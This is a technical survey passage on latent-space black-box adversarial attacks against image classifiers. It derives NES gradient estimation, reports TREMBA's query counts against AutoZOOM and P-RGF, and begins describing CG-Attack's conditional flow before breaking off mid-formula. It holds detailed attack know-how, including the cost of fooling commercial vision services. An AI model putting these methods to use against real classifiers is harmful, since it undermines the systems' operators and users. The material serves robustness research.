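# Latent-space black-box attacks on image classifiers: TREMBA, CG-Attack (CGA) and the data manifold

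## Attacking a classifier through its answers alone

A latent-space black-box attack aims to make an image classifier err when the attacker can only send it images and read its answers. The attacker adjusts a latent code rather than individual pixels. The code is a short list of numbers that a neural network called a decoder expands into either a full-size change to the image or a whole new image. A few hundred numbers should take fewer trials to tune than the 150,528 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which matters because each image sent to the classifier takes time, may cost money and may arouse suspicion. TREMBA (2020) and CG-Attack (2022) both use this approach.

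The attacker wants an adversarial example, an input changed so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would still give it its original label. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) date the first demonstration on convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, to 2013. They also mention work on evading spam filters that goes back to 2004, and note that decision trees and support vector machines are vulnerable too.

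The attacker starts with a clean image $x$, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and correct label $y$, adds a perturbation $\delta$, and submits $x+\delta$. The perturbation is meant to be too small to notice, so no pixel value may change by more than a budget $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs, where common budgets are 0.05 and 0.03125, or about 13 and 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Some papers limit the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$ instead, and query counts under the two kinds of budget are not comparable.

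An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, a targeted attack only with one label chosen in advance. The difference is large. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, ran the same pixel-space attack on the same network both ways. It needed 924 queries on average to produce any error and 12,283 to produce the label "tench", a fish. (A query is one input sent to the classifier under attack, the target model, together with its answer.)

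A label by itself is a poor guide for a search, since it stays the same under almost every small change and then flips all at once. Attackers therefore minimise something continuous, usually the margin loss that Carlini and Wagner used in their 2017 attack. With $F_j(x')$ for the score of class $j$ on the changed image $x'$, the untargeted version is

$$L(x') = \max\Big(F_y(x') - \max_{j\neq y} F_j(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

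The difference inside the formula is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the classifier is right, zero at a tie, and negative when the attack has succeeded. A targeted attack toward label $t$ replaces this difference with $\max_{j\neq t}F_j(x') - F_t(x')$. The constant $\kappa \ge 0$ sets how far past the tie the attack continues. A larger value makes the resulting image more likely to fool other classifiers too.

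### What the attacker gets to see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and all its parameters, and so can compute the gradient of the loss. The gradient has one slope per pixel value, and together these slopes give the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient and clips the image back into the budget.

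Black-box attacks work without access to the classifier's parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker sends no trial queries to the target model. They instead build an adversarial example on a surrogate model, a classifier they have full access to, and hope that it also fools the target. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) link the success of transfer attacks to how closely the two models' decision boundaries agree. Targeted attacks, which try to make the model predict a specific wrong class, transfer poorly.

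A score-based attack queries the classifier and uses the scores it returns for every class, while a decision-based attack uses only the top label. Many commercial services return scores for a few top classes, yet Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed explicitly for that case. Most score-based attacks, including TREMBA, therefore assume a target that returns more scores than the typical public service does.

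Access to a classifier's scores greatly reduces the number of queries an attack needs. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier at $\varepsilon=0.05$ under three levels of access. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the label alone. At the paper's quoted price for one commercial service, $2.40 per thousand queries, attacking a single image would cost about $28 with all scores and about $6,500 with the label alone.

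Label-only attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one family of them, in which the attacker picks a direction from the clean image, uses binary search to find how far along it the label changes, and treats that distance as a continuous quantity to minimise. Measuring each distance still takes several queries, whereas a score-based attacker gets a value of the loss from one.

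An attack can also combine these categories. TREMBA and CG-Attack use surrogate models in preparation and then use the target's scores to guide the search, which makes them hybrids in Suya and colleagues' terms.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can see a classifier's scores but not its parameters can still estimate the gradient of the loss. The obvious way is to change one pixel value at a time by a small amount and measure how the loss changes. This takes one query per pixel value, plus one for the original image. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) puts the total at 268,204 queries for a single gradient of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with slightly larger inputs.

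Natural evolution strategy (NES) gets a rougher gradient from far fewer queries. It replaces the loss at $x$ with the average loss in a small Gaussian cloud around $x$. Let $\theta = x + \sigma u$, where $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ sets the width of the cloud, and let $\pi(\theta\mid x)$ be the density of $\theta$. The smoothed loss is

$$J(x) = \int L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta .$$

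Now differentiate with respect to $x$. Only the density depends on $x$, so the unknown gradient of the classifier never appears:

$$\nabla J(x) = \int L(\theta)\,\nabla_x \pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta .$$

Since $\nabla_x\pi = \pi\,\nabla_x\log\pi$, the integral is again an average over the cloud:

$$\nabla J(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta)\,\nabla_x\log\pi(\theta\mid x)\big].$$

For a Gaussian, $\nabla_x\log\pi(\theta\mid x) = (\theta-x)/\sigma^2 = u/\sigma$. Replacing the expectation with an average over $b$ random draws gives the estimate:

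$$\hat g = \frac{1}{b\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{b} L(x+\sigma u_k)\,u_k .$$

The estimate $\hat g$ is computed by trying $b$ random nudges, weighting each by the resulting loss, and adding them up. This sum is noisy because the part of the loss that all the nudges share multiplies every random vector but carries no information about direction. Ilyas and colleagues cancel that part by querying each nudge together with its opposite, which makes the weight $L(x+\sigma u)-L(x-\sigma u)$. Their attack then moves every pixel value by a fixed step according to the sign of $\hat g$ and clips the image back into the budget.

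### Why pixel search is slow

How good is the estimate? Suppose that the loss is roughly linear near $x$, with true gradient $g$ scaled to length 1, and that the shared part has cancelled. The estimate is then the average of $(g\cdot u_k)\,u_k$ over the $b$ draws. Its component along $g$ comes out near 1, as it should. But there are $d-1$ other directions, and in each of them the estimate picks up a random error of variance $1/b$. Those errors add up to a stray vector of squared length about $(d-1)/b$, so the cosine of the angle between estimate and truth is about

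$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)/b}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{b}{b+d}} .$$

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general theorem for random-direction estimates, and the same expression follows from it.

With $b=20$ and $d=150{,}528$, the cosine is about 0.01, so the estimated direction is nearly perpendicular to the true one. To a first approximation, a step along it lowers the loss a hundredth as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. For a latent code of 512 numbers, 20 draws give a cosine of about 0.19. Matching that in pixel space would take 5,880 draws per step.

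A gradient estimate with a cosine of 0.19 can still be useful, because attacks tolerate inaccurate gradients. *Prior Convictions* gave a one-step attack the correct gradient sign on a random fifth of the pixel values and random signs on the rest, and at $\varepsilon=0.05$ it still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Better averaging won't improve the pixel-space estimate much, because the paper also proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Any large reduction in queries has to come from prior knowledge. The paper uses the fact that gradients are similar at successive steps and at neighbouring pixels. Using both similarities reduced the average from 1,735 queries to 1,117, and failures from 22.2% of images to 4.6%.

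A small search space is the same sort of prior knowledge, and it can be wrong. The 0.19 measures agreement with the gradient only inside the small space, so it means little if the directions that fool the classifier lie mostly outside. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) quantifies this for a decision-based attack that draws its nudges from an $n$-dimensional subspace. If $\rho$ is the share of the true gradient's length that lies in the subspace, the expected cosine from $B$ queries is about $c\,\rho\sqrt{B/n}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0.64 and 1. A random subspace of a $d$-dimensional image space has $\rho\approx\sqrt{n/d}$, so $n$ cancels and shrinking the subspace doesn't raise the expected cosine. A subspace of smooth patterns does better. With a sixteenth of the dimensions, it kept half of the gradient's length, which by the formula doubles the cosine from about 0.02 to 0.04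 (the paper gives 0.06).

Searching a latent space with fewer dimensions can save queries, but experiments show that whether it does depends on what the decoder has learned. AutoZOOM, an attack from 2018, searches the latent space of a network trained only to reproduce natural images. When Huang and Zhang reduced that space to 512 dimensions, AutoZOOM's success rate in untargeted attacks on four ImageNet classifiers dropped from around 95% to between 64% and 72%, and the average number of queries rose from roughly 4,000–5,000 to 16,000–20,000.

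### The pixel-space attacks that serve as yardsticks

Claims of saved queries are always relative to something, and the same five methods keep coming up.

NES is the attack derived above, applied directly to the pixels.

*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses the same mathematics for a different purpose, to learn the centre of a Gaussian distribution whose samples, once clipped to the budget, are likely to be adversarial. It standardises the losses in each batch before weighting the samples. On ImageNet, it draws smaller patterns and enlarges them.

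*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduces SimBA, which changes an image along one direction at a time without estimating a gradient. Each direction is either a single pixel value or a low-frequency wave pattern. SimBA adds a small step along it, and subtracts the step instead if the correct class's probability did not fall. Each update takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries. The results suggest that restricting the search can make some images harder to attack. In targeted attacks, the wave patterns had a lower median than single pixels, 4,854 queries against 7,038, but they still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries. The pixel version eventually succeeded on every image.

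SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2020), estimates only the sign of each gradient entry. It flips the signs of blocks of pixels, keeps a flip if the loss improves, and then repeats this with smaller blocks.

Square Attack starts from vertical stripes of colour, then repeatedly recolours a randomly placed square, changing its pixels by as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the loss falls. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter in untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

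Square Attack complicates the argument from dimension. It works in pixel space without a surrogate model or gradient estimates, so the cosine formula does not describe it. In 2023, Suya and colleagues still considered efficient random search of this type the state of the art for attacks within a fixed budget, so outperforming only NES is a modest result for a latent-space attack.

### Latent codes, decoders and their two uses

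Four kinds of generative model supply the decoders.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained to reproduce an input image. The encoder compresses the image into a short code $z$, and the decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. An attacker with an autoencoder can therefore use the encoder to get a starting code for any image.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a decoder, usually called the generator, that turns random codes into images, and a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones. "Adversarial" refers to the competition between the two networks, not to adversarial examples. A standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the code that reproduces a given photograph requires a separate search, which often finds only an approximate match.

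A normalising flow is an invertible network that turns a simple distribution into a complex one and gives the exact probability of any output. Its latent code has as many dimensions as its output, so a flow alone does not reduce the number of dimensions to search. To reduce it, a designer has to make the flow's output small and enlarge it afterwards.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It decodes by starting from noise and removing it over many steps, so the starting noise can serve as the code. Many diffusion models run this process in the compressed space of a separate autoencoder, which gives the attacker a second, smaller space to search.

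With any of these, the attacker can run NES on $z$ instead of on the pixels. The derivation stays the same because it does not depend on how the loss is computed from the perturbed variables. However, how the attacker uses the decoder's output does matter.

One option is to decode a perturbation and add it to the clean image:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\tanh\big(D(z)\big).$$

TREMBA uses this form. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so every code yields a change within the budget and the attacker never has to clip it. CG-Attack also adds its decoder's output to the image. The decoder has learned patterns that fool classifiers, and $x'$ is the original photograph with such a pattern laid over it. Nothing in the construction makes the sum resemble a natural photograph.

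The other option is to decode the whole image:

$$x' = D(z).$$

The generative model produces every candidate image, which is a direct reason to expect this kind of attack to stay on the data manifold, the low-dimensional set near which natural images are thought to lie. However, the attack no longer automatically limits how much each pixel changes. A small change in $z$ can shift an outline or alter a face, changing many pixels by far more than 0.05, and the decoder may not reproduce the original photograph exactly even before the attack begins. The attacker therefore needs another way to ensure that a person would still give the image its original label.

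The decoder's training data do not determine which kind an attack is. AutoZOOM's decoder was trained on natural images, but the attack adds the decoder's output to the clean image as a perturbation, so there is no more reason to expect the images it submits to be natural than there is for TREMBA's.

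## TREMBA: searching the latent space of a perturbation generator

AutoZOOM moved the search from pixels to a latent code before TREMBA did. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) designed it to speed up ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. AutoZOOM measures the loss along one random direction per step, which takes two queries. It draws that direction in a small space, and a decoder enlarges it to a full-size perturbation. On ImageNet the small space has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, about 1.15% of the values in a 299 by 299 colour image. The decoder is half of an autoencoder that Tu and colleagues trained only to reproduce its inputs, about 9,000 photographs.

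In targeted attacks on 50 images against Inception v3, AutoZOOM always succeeded and took 13,525 queries on average, while ZOO took 2.2 million and failed on 24% of the images. Both methods searched equally small spaces in this test, so the reduction came from AutoZOOM's gradient estimate, which needs fewer queries. The small space also mattered, because the same estimate applied to the full image produced no successful attack within 200,000 queries. The autoencoder's training mattered much less. When Tu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with ordinary image enlargement, which needs no training, the average rose only to 14,229.

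That near tie suggests the problem was the autoencoder's training, which teaches it to reproduce what photographs contain but doesn't reward patterns that change a classifier's scores. Tu and colleagues had reason to hope the decoder would help more, because successful perturbations can resemble a faint shadow of the target class, and a decoder that can draw objects might also draw such shadows. In practice, it seems to have contributed little beyond smoothness.

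Other groups found AutoZOOM weak against ordinary classifiers. Cheng and colleagues compared it with NES on three ImageNet networks, with a fixed limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length and at most 10,000 queries per image. On all three networks, AutoZOOM succeeded less often (85% to 96%, against 95% to 99% for NES) and used more queries. Guo and colleagues list the average length of its targeted perturbations as 26.74, against 7 to 11 for three other attacks, although the AutoZOOM figure comes from a different network.

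### Training the generator on surrogates

Huang and Zhang presented TREMBA at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020. They kept the small latent space but changed what the decoder learns. The name stands for "transferable embedding based black-box attack", where "embedding" means a latent code.

The first stage takes place entirely on the attacker's own computer. An encoder $E$ turns a clean image $x$ into a code $z=E(x)$, and a decoder $D$ turns the code into a perturbation

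$$\delta = \varepsilon\tanh\big(D(E(x))\big).$$

The attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, passes the sum through a surrogate model, and uses the surrogate's scores to compute the targeted or untargeted margin loss given earlier. Because the attacker has full access to the surrogate, backpropagation gives the exact gradient of this loss with respect to every weight in $E$ and $D$, while the surrogate's weights stay fixed. The generator (the encoder and decoder together) learns to fool the surrogate on many images without any queries to the target model.

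This hinge loss becomes constant once the wrong class leads by $\kappa$. With $\kappa=0$, an image would stop contributing to training as soon as the surrogate misclassified it. The perturbed image would then lie at the surrogate's decision boundary, and another classifier's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place. Huang and Zhang set $\kappa=200$, measured in raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, and report that any large value works. This lead is so large that training probably never reaches it, so the generator keeps making its perturbations more effective.

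On ImageNet, the encoder has eight convolutional layers and halves the width and height of the image four times. For a 224 by 224 image, the published layer list implies a code of 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 numbers, about one for every 96 pixel values. The decoder doubles the width and height four times to return to full size. The encoder and decoder are structured like an autoencoder, but the output does not have to resemble the input.

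Because the tanh keeps every perturbation within the budget, the search doesn't need a projection step to return to a permitted code after each update. In pixel space, projection only means clipping each value. In latent space, without the tanh, the codes whose decoded perturbations stay within the budget would form a complicated region, and finding the nearest point in it would require a separate search. With the tanh, the attacker only has to clip pixels that were already close to pure black or white, to keep the image valid. The drawback is that tanh is almost flat when the raw decoder output is large. At $\varepsilon=0.03125$, a raw output of 0.8 becomes a pixel change of 0.021, and an output of 3 already gives 0.0311. When a pixel change is that close to its limit, small changes in the code have almost no effect on it.

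According to Huang and Zhang, earlier attacks that trained perturbation generators needed many queries to fit a local classifier to each new unknown target model. TREMBA uses the same generator for every image and target model without refitting it, and uses queries only to adjust the latent code.

### Searching with the target model's scores

The second stage begins with $z_0=E(x)$. The attacker submits $x+\varepsilon\tanh(D(z_0))$ and stops if the target model gets it wrong, having spent one query. Otherwise they draw $b$ codes around the current one, decode them all, submit the resulting images, and compute the margin loss from the target's scores. The NES update is

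$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{\eta}{b\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{b} L\big(x+\varepsilon\tanh D(z_t+\sigma u_k)\big)\,u_k ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the other symbols are as in the earlier derivation. The decoder's weights no longer change. Huang and Zhang used 20 draws per update and stopped after 50,000 queries. They also left out the sign function that the usual NES attack applies to its estimate, since earlier work had found that attacks do better without it.

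Here is one update on a two-number code, with invented scores. Let $z=(1,0)$, $\sigma=0.5$, $b=4$ and $\eta=1$, and suppose the four draws lie along the axes.

| Draw $u_k$ | Code tried | Correct class's score | Best wrong score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 6.1 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| (0, −1) | (1, −0.5) | 5.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

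Multiplying each draw by its loss and adding the results gives $(1.6-2.5,\;2.2-1.7)=(-0.9,\;0.5)$. Dividing by $b\sigma=2$ gives the estimate $(-0.45,\;0.25)$, and stepping against it moves the code to $(1.45,\;-0.25)$. If the loss is roughly linear here, it falls from about 2.0 to about 1.5. The correct class still scores highest, so the attacker needs more updates. The draws in this example come in opposite pairs, which cancels the part of the loss that the two draws in a pair share. TREMBA's published algorithm draws its codes independently, so real estimates are noisier than this one.

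The example uses two numbers for simplicity, but the actual code has 1,568, and each controls a pattern spread over part of the image. A small change to the code can therefore change thousands of pixels together, in a combination the decoder learned when it was trained to fool the surrogates.

### Results on ImageNet

Huang and Zhang used 49,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to train the generator and the other 1,000 to test the attacks. They used VGG16, ResNet18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet together as surrogates. The targets were VGG19 and ResNet34, which are larger versions of two of the surrogates, and DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, which have different designs. Every attack had a perturbation budget of 0.03125.

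The main competing method, P-RGF by Cheng and colleagues, also uses the surrogates. It estimates the target's gradient from random directions biased toward the surrogate's gradient, with a stronger bias when the two gradients agree better. Huang and Zhang strengthened P-RGF by starting it from a perturbation already optimised on the surrogates, a variant they called Trans-P-RGF. Trans-NES is ordinary NES in pixel space, started from the same kind of perturbation.

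The table gives success rates and mean queries for targeted attacks toward "tench". The means also include the queries made on images where the attack failed, which pushes AutoZOOM's mean close to the 50,000-query limit.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 94.9%, 12,283 | 93.9%, 14,418 | 95.7%, 12,538 | 97.8%, 10,276 |
| Trans-NES | 96.3%, 6,854 | 96.0%, 8,737 | 96.6%, 8,627 | 98.0%, 9,375 |
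| Trans-P-RGF | 98.1%, 2,262 | 93.6%, 6,309 | 94.7%, 7,263 | 91.6%, 10,048 |
| AutoZOOM | 25.8%, 40,195 | 26.3%, 39,681 | 32.0%, 37,628 | 27.0%, 39,689 |
| TREMBA | 98.5%, 853 | 96.4%, 1,206 | 98.5%, 1,124 | 99.2%, 1,210 |

TREMBA's advantage over Trans-P-RGF is smallest on VGG19, a close relative of one surrogate, where it needs 2.7 times fewer queries. On MobileNetV2 it needs 8.3 times fewer. Both attacks draw on the same four surrogates, so the difference must lie in how they use them. Trans-P-RGF uses the surrogates' gradient throughout the attack, and Cheng and colleagues had themselves found that this gradient agrees with the target's at first but less and less as the attack proceeds. TREMBA doesn't query the surrogates during the search. It relies on a decoder already trained against them on 49,000 images to produce perturbations that tend to work.

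Untargeted attacks succeeded on every image and took an average of 88, 183, 172 and 61 queries on the same four networks. Trans-P-RGF took between 130 and 806. Huang and Zhang also tried CombOpt, a combinatorial search that uses no surrogate. It took about 500 to 570 queries in untargeted attacks and 7,000 to 9,800 in targeted ones. They did not test Square Attack.

With a larger perturbation budget of 0.05, TREMBA's untargeted averages fell to between 8 and 27 queries. Because a single update takes 20 queries, an average of 8 is only possible if more than 60% of the images fooled the target on the first query, before any search. In these easy cases TREMBA is close to a pure transfer attack, and its success comes mostly from the generator. Targeted attacks are a better test of the latent search, since even at this larger budget they took 224 to 443 queries on average, or roughly 11 to 22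 updates.

On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, TREMBA again needed the fewest queries, from 470 to 1,359 on three networks with a budget of 0.2. On one network, though, its success rate was 98.0%, lower than the 98.7% for Trans-NES.

### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by training it on adversarial examples. Huang and Zhang attacked two such models without choosing a target class. The first was a ResNeXt network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The second was an ImageNet model with added layers that remove noise from its internal features. Each surrogate had a similar defence to its target, so the attacker had to know roughly how the target was defended.

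TREMBA fooled the defended CIFAR-10 model on 42.7% of images and the defended ImageNet model on 49.6%, using an average of 2,528 and 5,985 queries respectively. AutoZOOM needed more than 14,000 queries but came second on both, at 33.7% and 38.8%, which is surprising because it did so badly against ordinary classifiers. Huang and Zhang suspect that AutoZOOM's smooth, low-frequency patterns work better against defended models. If so, which patterns are useful depends on how the target was trained, and the decoder's training only has to match that target's weaknesses.

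Defended surrogates were hard for the generator to fool, so the encoder produced a poor starting code. Huang and Zhang therefore tried improving the code by gradient descent on the surrogate before sending any queries. This raised the success rate early in the search but made little difference by the end. After 50,000 queries, the attack had succeeded on 41.6% of the CIFAR-10 images and 50.4% of the ImageNet images.

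### What the ablations vary

An ablation changes one part of a method to find out how much that part contributes. The most important one here changes the size of the code, and Huang and Zhang ran it on AutoZOOM instead of TREMBA. AutoZOOM got much worse when they cut its code to 512 numbers, about a third of TREMBA's 1,568. By the cosine formula, 20 draws should give a better direction in the 512-dimensional space (0.19) than in TREMBA's (0.11), yet AutoZOOM needed at least 80 times as many queries as TREMBA on every network. When they also changed the size of the subspace in Trans-P-RGF to match TREMBA's, its average got worse on three networks and better on one.

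So a small space is not enough by itself. Huang and Zhang never varied the size of TREMBA's latent code, so how small it should be remains an open question in their work.

Their other tests changed the surrogates, the budget and the number of draws:

- With two or three surrogates instead of four, TREMBA still beat Trans-NES and Trans-P-RGF in targeted attacks, and all three attacks improved as the number of surrogates grew. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) offers a reason. Even networks of one family pick up different information about a class, and a generator trained against several of them transfers better than one trained against any single member.
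- A generator trained at a budget of 0.03125 also did best at 0.02 and 0.04. The attacker only has to change the $\varepsilon$ in front of the tanh.
- In untargeted attacks on DenseNet121, TREMBA took 150 queries with 10 draws per update and 299 with 50. Rough estimates were evidently good enough, and the extra draws were mostly wasted.

Huang and Zhang gave every attack 20 draws per step, although AutoZOOM's designers let it start with one. This probably did not put AutoZOOM at a disadvantage, since in the last test its success rate on DenseNet121 rose from 91% with 10 draws to 97% with 50.

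### Do class-like patterns explain the gain?

Huang and Zhang think TREMBA works because its decoder learns patterns that belong to the target class. When they amplified the perturbations for "tench" tenfold, they saw something like fish scales. Perturbations for bird classes contained feathers, and those for snakes contained snake bodies. Projected gradient descent on the same surrogates produced what looked like noise. Any classifier that recognises a tench has presumably learned about scales, so a faint layer of scales should also work on networks the attacker has never seen. They add that successful perturbations are concentrated in small regions of pixel space but spread more widely through the latent space, so a random search there is more likely to find them.

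Seeing the target class in pictures of perturbations is weak evidence that it is there, because people easily see objects in noise. Later work on similar generators used a better test. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) scaled up the perturbation and fed it to a classifier without a photograph. That classifier and others assigned it to the target class with high confidence, whereas a perturbation from a gradient attack on a single image behaved like noise in the same test. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) repeated the test with a different generator and got the same result on several classifiers. So perturbations from a trained generator can contain features that classifiers recognise as the target class, although neither paper tested TREMBA's perturbations this way.

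Gradient attacks can also produce such patterns, without a generator. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) ran an object detector on targeted adversarial images from several gradient attacks and counted those in which it found the target class. The paper's own attack, which it presents as the most transferable, had the most detections. That fits the explanation but doesn't establish the direction of causation. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) proves a lower bound on targeted transfer that rises as an image contains more content related to the target. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that such content never reduces the evidence for the target in an ideal classifier and that real classifiers stay within a fixed distance of the ideal.

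The explanation fits untargeted attacks less well. According to *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), untargeted perturbations generally have no recognisable meaning, except those made with CLIP, a model that links images to text. Yet TREMBA also saves queries in untargeted attacks, where the decoder has no target class to draw. Perhaps the decoder only has to learn patterns that many classifiers respond to in the same way. Those patterns would tend to look like the target class in targeted attacks, but needn't look like anything recognisable in untargeted ones.

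AutoZOOM's failure supports this broader version, but its decoder differs from TREMBA's in architecture as well as in what it learned, because Huang and Zhang found their own layers unsuitable for AutoZOOM and used the original ones. TREMBA also starts from a code that its encoder was trained to make adversarial. None of the ablations starts it from a neutral code, so these results don't show how much of the reduction in queries comes from the starting point and how much from the shape of the space. A head start alone isn't enough, since Trans-NES also had one and still took 6,854 queries or more in targeted attacks.

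### Limits

Targeted attacks need a separate generator for every target class, so covering ImageNet would take 1,000 of them. Training each one takes 500 passes over 49,000 images, which sends 24.5 million images through each of the four surrogates. Huang and Zhang suggest that one generator might take the class as an extra input, but they did not build it. The six target classes they report are a fish, three birds, a lizard and a snake, which all have distinctive scales or feathers. A class without a typical texture, such as "envelope", might be harder to imprint on a photograph.

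The attacker also needs good surrogates and training images. *RobustBlack* (2024), an evaluation of black-box attacks on defended models, identifies dependence on pretrained models as TREMBA's main shortcoming. In TREMBA's ImageNet experiments, the surrogates and training images matched the targets about as closely as possible, because the surrogates and targets had learned the same 1,000 classes and the generator's training images came from the same collection as the images under attack. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* that with a badly mismatched surrogate, attacks of this type may do worse than plain gradient estimation, which needs no surrogate.

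EigenBA, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, does not require training a generator. It uses one pretrained network, the surrogate, to work out which small changes to the image would most alter that network's internal features. It then tries those changes on the target one at a time, as SimBA does, and keeps the ones that help. Because EigenBA uses the surrogate's internal features and not its class scores, the surrogate and target can have different classes. Zhou and colleagues tested it, for example, with a surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 and a target trained on CIFAR-10. However, EigenBA lacks the benefit TREMBA gets from training on thousands of images in advance.

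The last limit comes from freezing the decoder. TREMBA can only submit perturbations of the form $\varepsilon\tanh(D(z))$, which make up a 1,568-dimensional surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions. If no perturbation on that surface fools the target model, more queries won't help. This limit had little effect on undefended models. It may explain the lower success rate on MNIST, but on ImageNet, at the budget of 0.03125, no other attack had a higher success rate than TREMBA. A target that differs more from the surrogates could be vulnerable to perturbations that the decoder never learned to produce, and querying the target can't fix this because its scores are used only to update the code $z$.

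Later attacks loosened this restriction. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), CG-Attack keeps some of the parameters it learned from surrogates and updates the rest using the target's outputs, and its successor MCG trains a generator to adapt to a new target within a few queries.

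## CG-Attack (CGA): learning a distribution of perturbations with a normalising flow

Someone attacking a real service rarely has surrogates as well matched to the target as TREMBA's were, because the service may run an unfamiliar architecture, trained on unknown images to recognise classes that no surrogate has. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, call such differences "surrogate biases". If they are large, what an attack learned from the surrogates can misdirect its search. Feng and colleagues designed CG-Attack, which reached its final form in 2022, to withstand these biases. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call it CGA in *DifAttack++*. Feng and colleagues' experiments cover the closed-set setting, where surrogates and target share training data and classes, and two open-set settings, where they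 do not.

CG-Attack learns a distribution of perturbations for each image instead of a single perturbation. For a given classifier and clean image, the conditional adversarial distribution is the distribution of perturbations that succeed. An attacker who could sample from the target's distribution would need only one query per image. TREMBA's training rewards only the perturbation decoded from the encoder's code and does nothing to make the surrounding codes useful, although the search then samples from a Gaussian around that code.

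The distribution depends on the image because most perturbations that work on one image fail on others. In the supplement to the 2022 version, Feng and colleagues drew random perturbations around 100 CIFAR-10 images and kept 10,000 successful ones for each. Most of these failed on the other images. However, the test covered only random noise, and patterns from a trained generator may transfer better.

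### The conditional flow

CG-Attack models the distribution with a conditional version of Glow, a normalising flow for images. The flow starts from a vector $z_0$ of independent standard normal numbers, one for each number in the perturbation, and computes

$$z=\mu+\sigma\odot z_0,\qquad \delta=g(z;x,\phi).$$

The vectors $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give a centre and a width for each entry of the code $z$, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The invertible network $g$, with parameters $\phi$, turns the code into a perturbation. Parts of $g$ take the clean image $x$ as input, so the same code produces different perturbations for different images.

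The flow has 24 steps. Each one rescales its input, mixes the channels, and applies a coupling layer, which splits the numbers into two halves, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The layer leaves $v_1$ unchanged and replaces $v_2$ with $s\odot v_2+b$, where a small network computes $s$ and $b$ from $v_1$ and the clean image. If an entry of $v_2$ is 3, with $s=0.5$ and $b=1$, the output is 2.5. To go backwards, the flow recomputes $s$ and $b$ from $v_1$ and computes $(2.5-1)/0.5=3$. The small network can be arbitrarily complicated because the flow never inverts it.

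Exact probabilities come from the same structure. Multiplying by 0.5 packs the outputs twice as tightly, so their density doubles. Keeping track of all such factors gives the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(\delta\mid x)=\log\mathcal N(z_0;0,I)-\sum_j\log\sigma_j+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial\delta}\right| .$$

Here $z$ is the code that $g$ maps to $\delta$, and $z_0=(z-\mu)/\sigma$. The term with $\mathcal N$ is the density of the starting vector, and the other two terms correct for the stretching by $\sigma$ and by $g$.

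### Training without a stock of adversarial examples

The usual way to fit a flow is to collect samples and raise the probability that the flow gives them. For CG-Attack, this would mean running a great many attacks on the surrogates first, which is slow. Feng and colleagues instead define the distribution they want with a formula. Within the budget, they set

$$p_E(\delta\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lambda L(x+\delta)}}{Z(x)},$$

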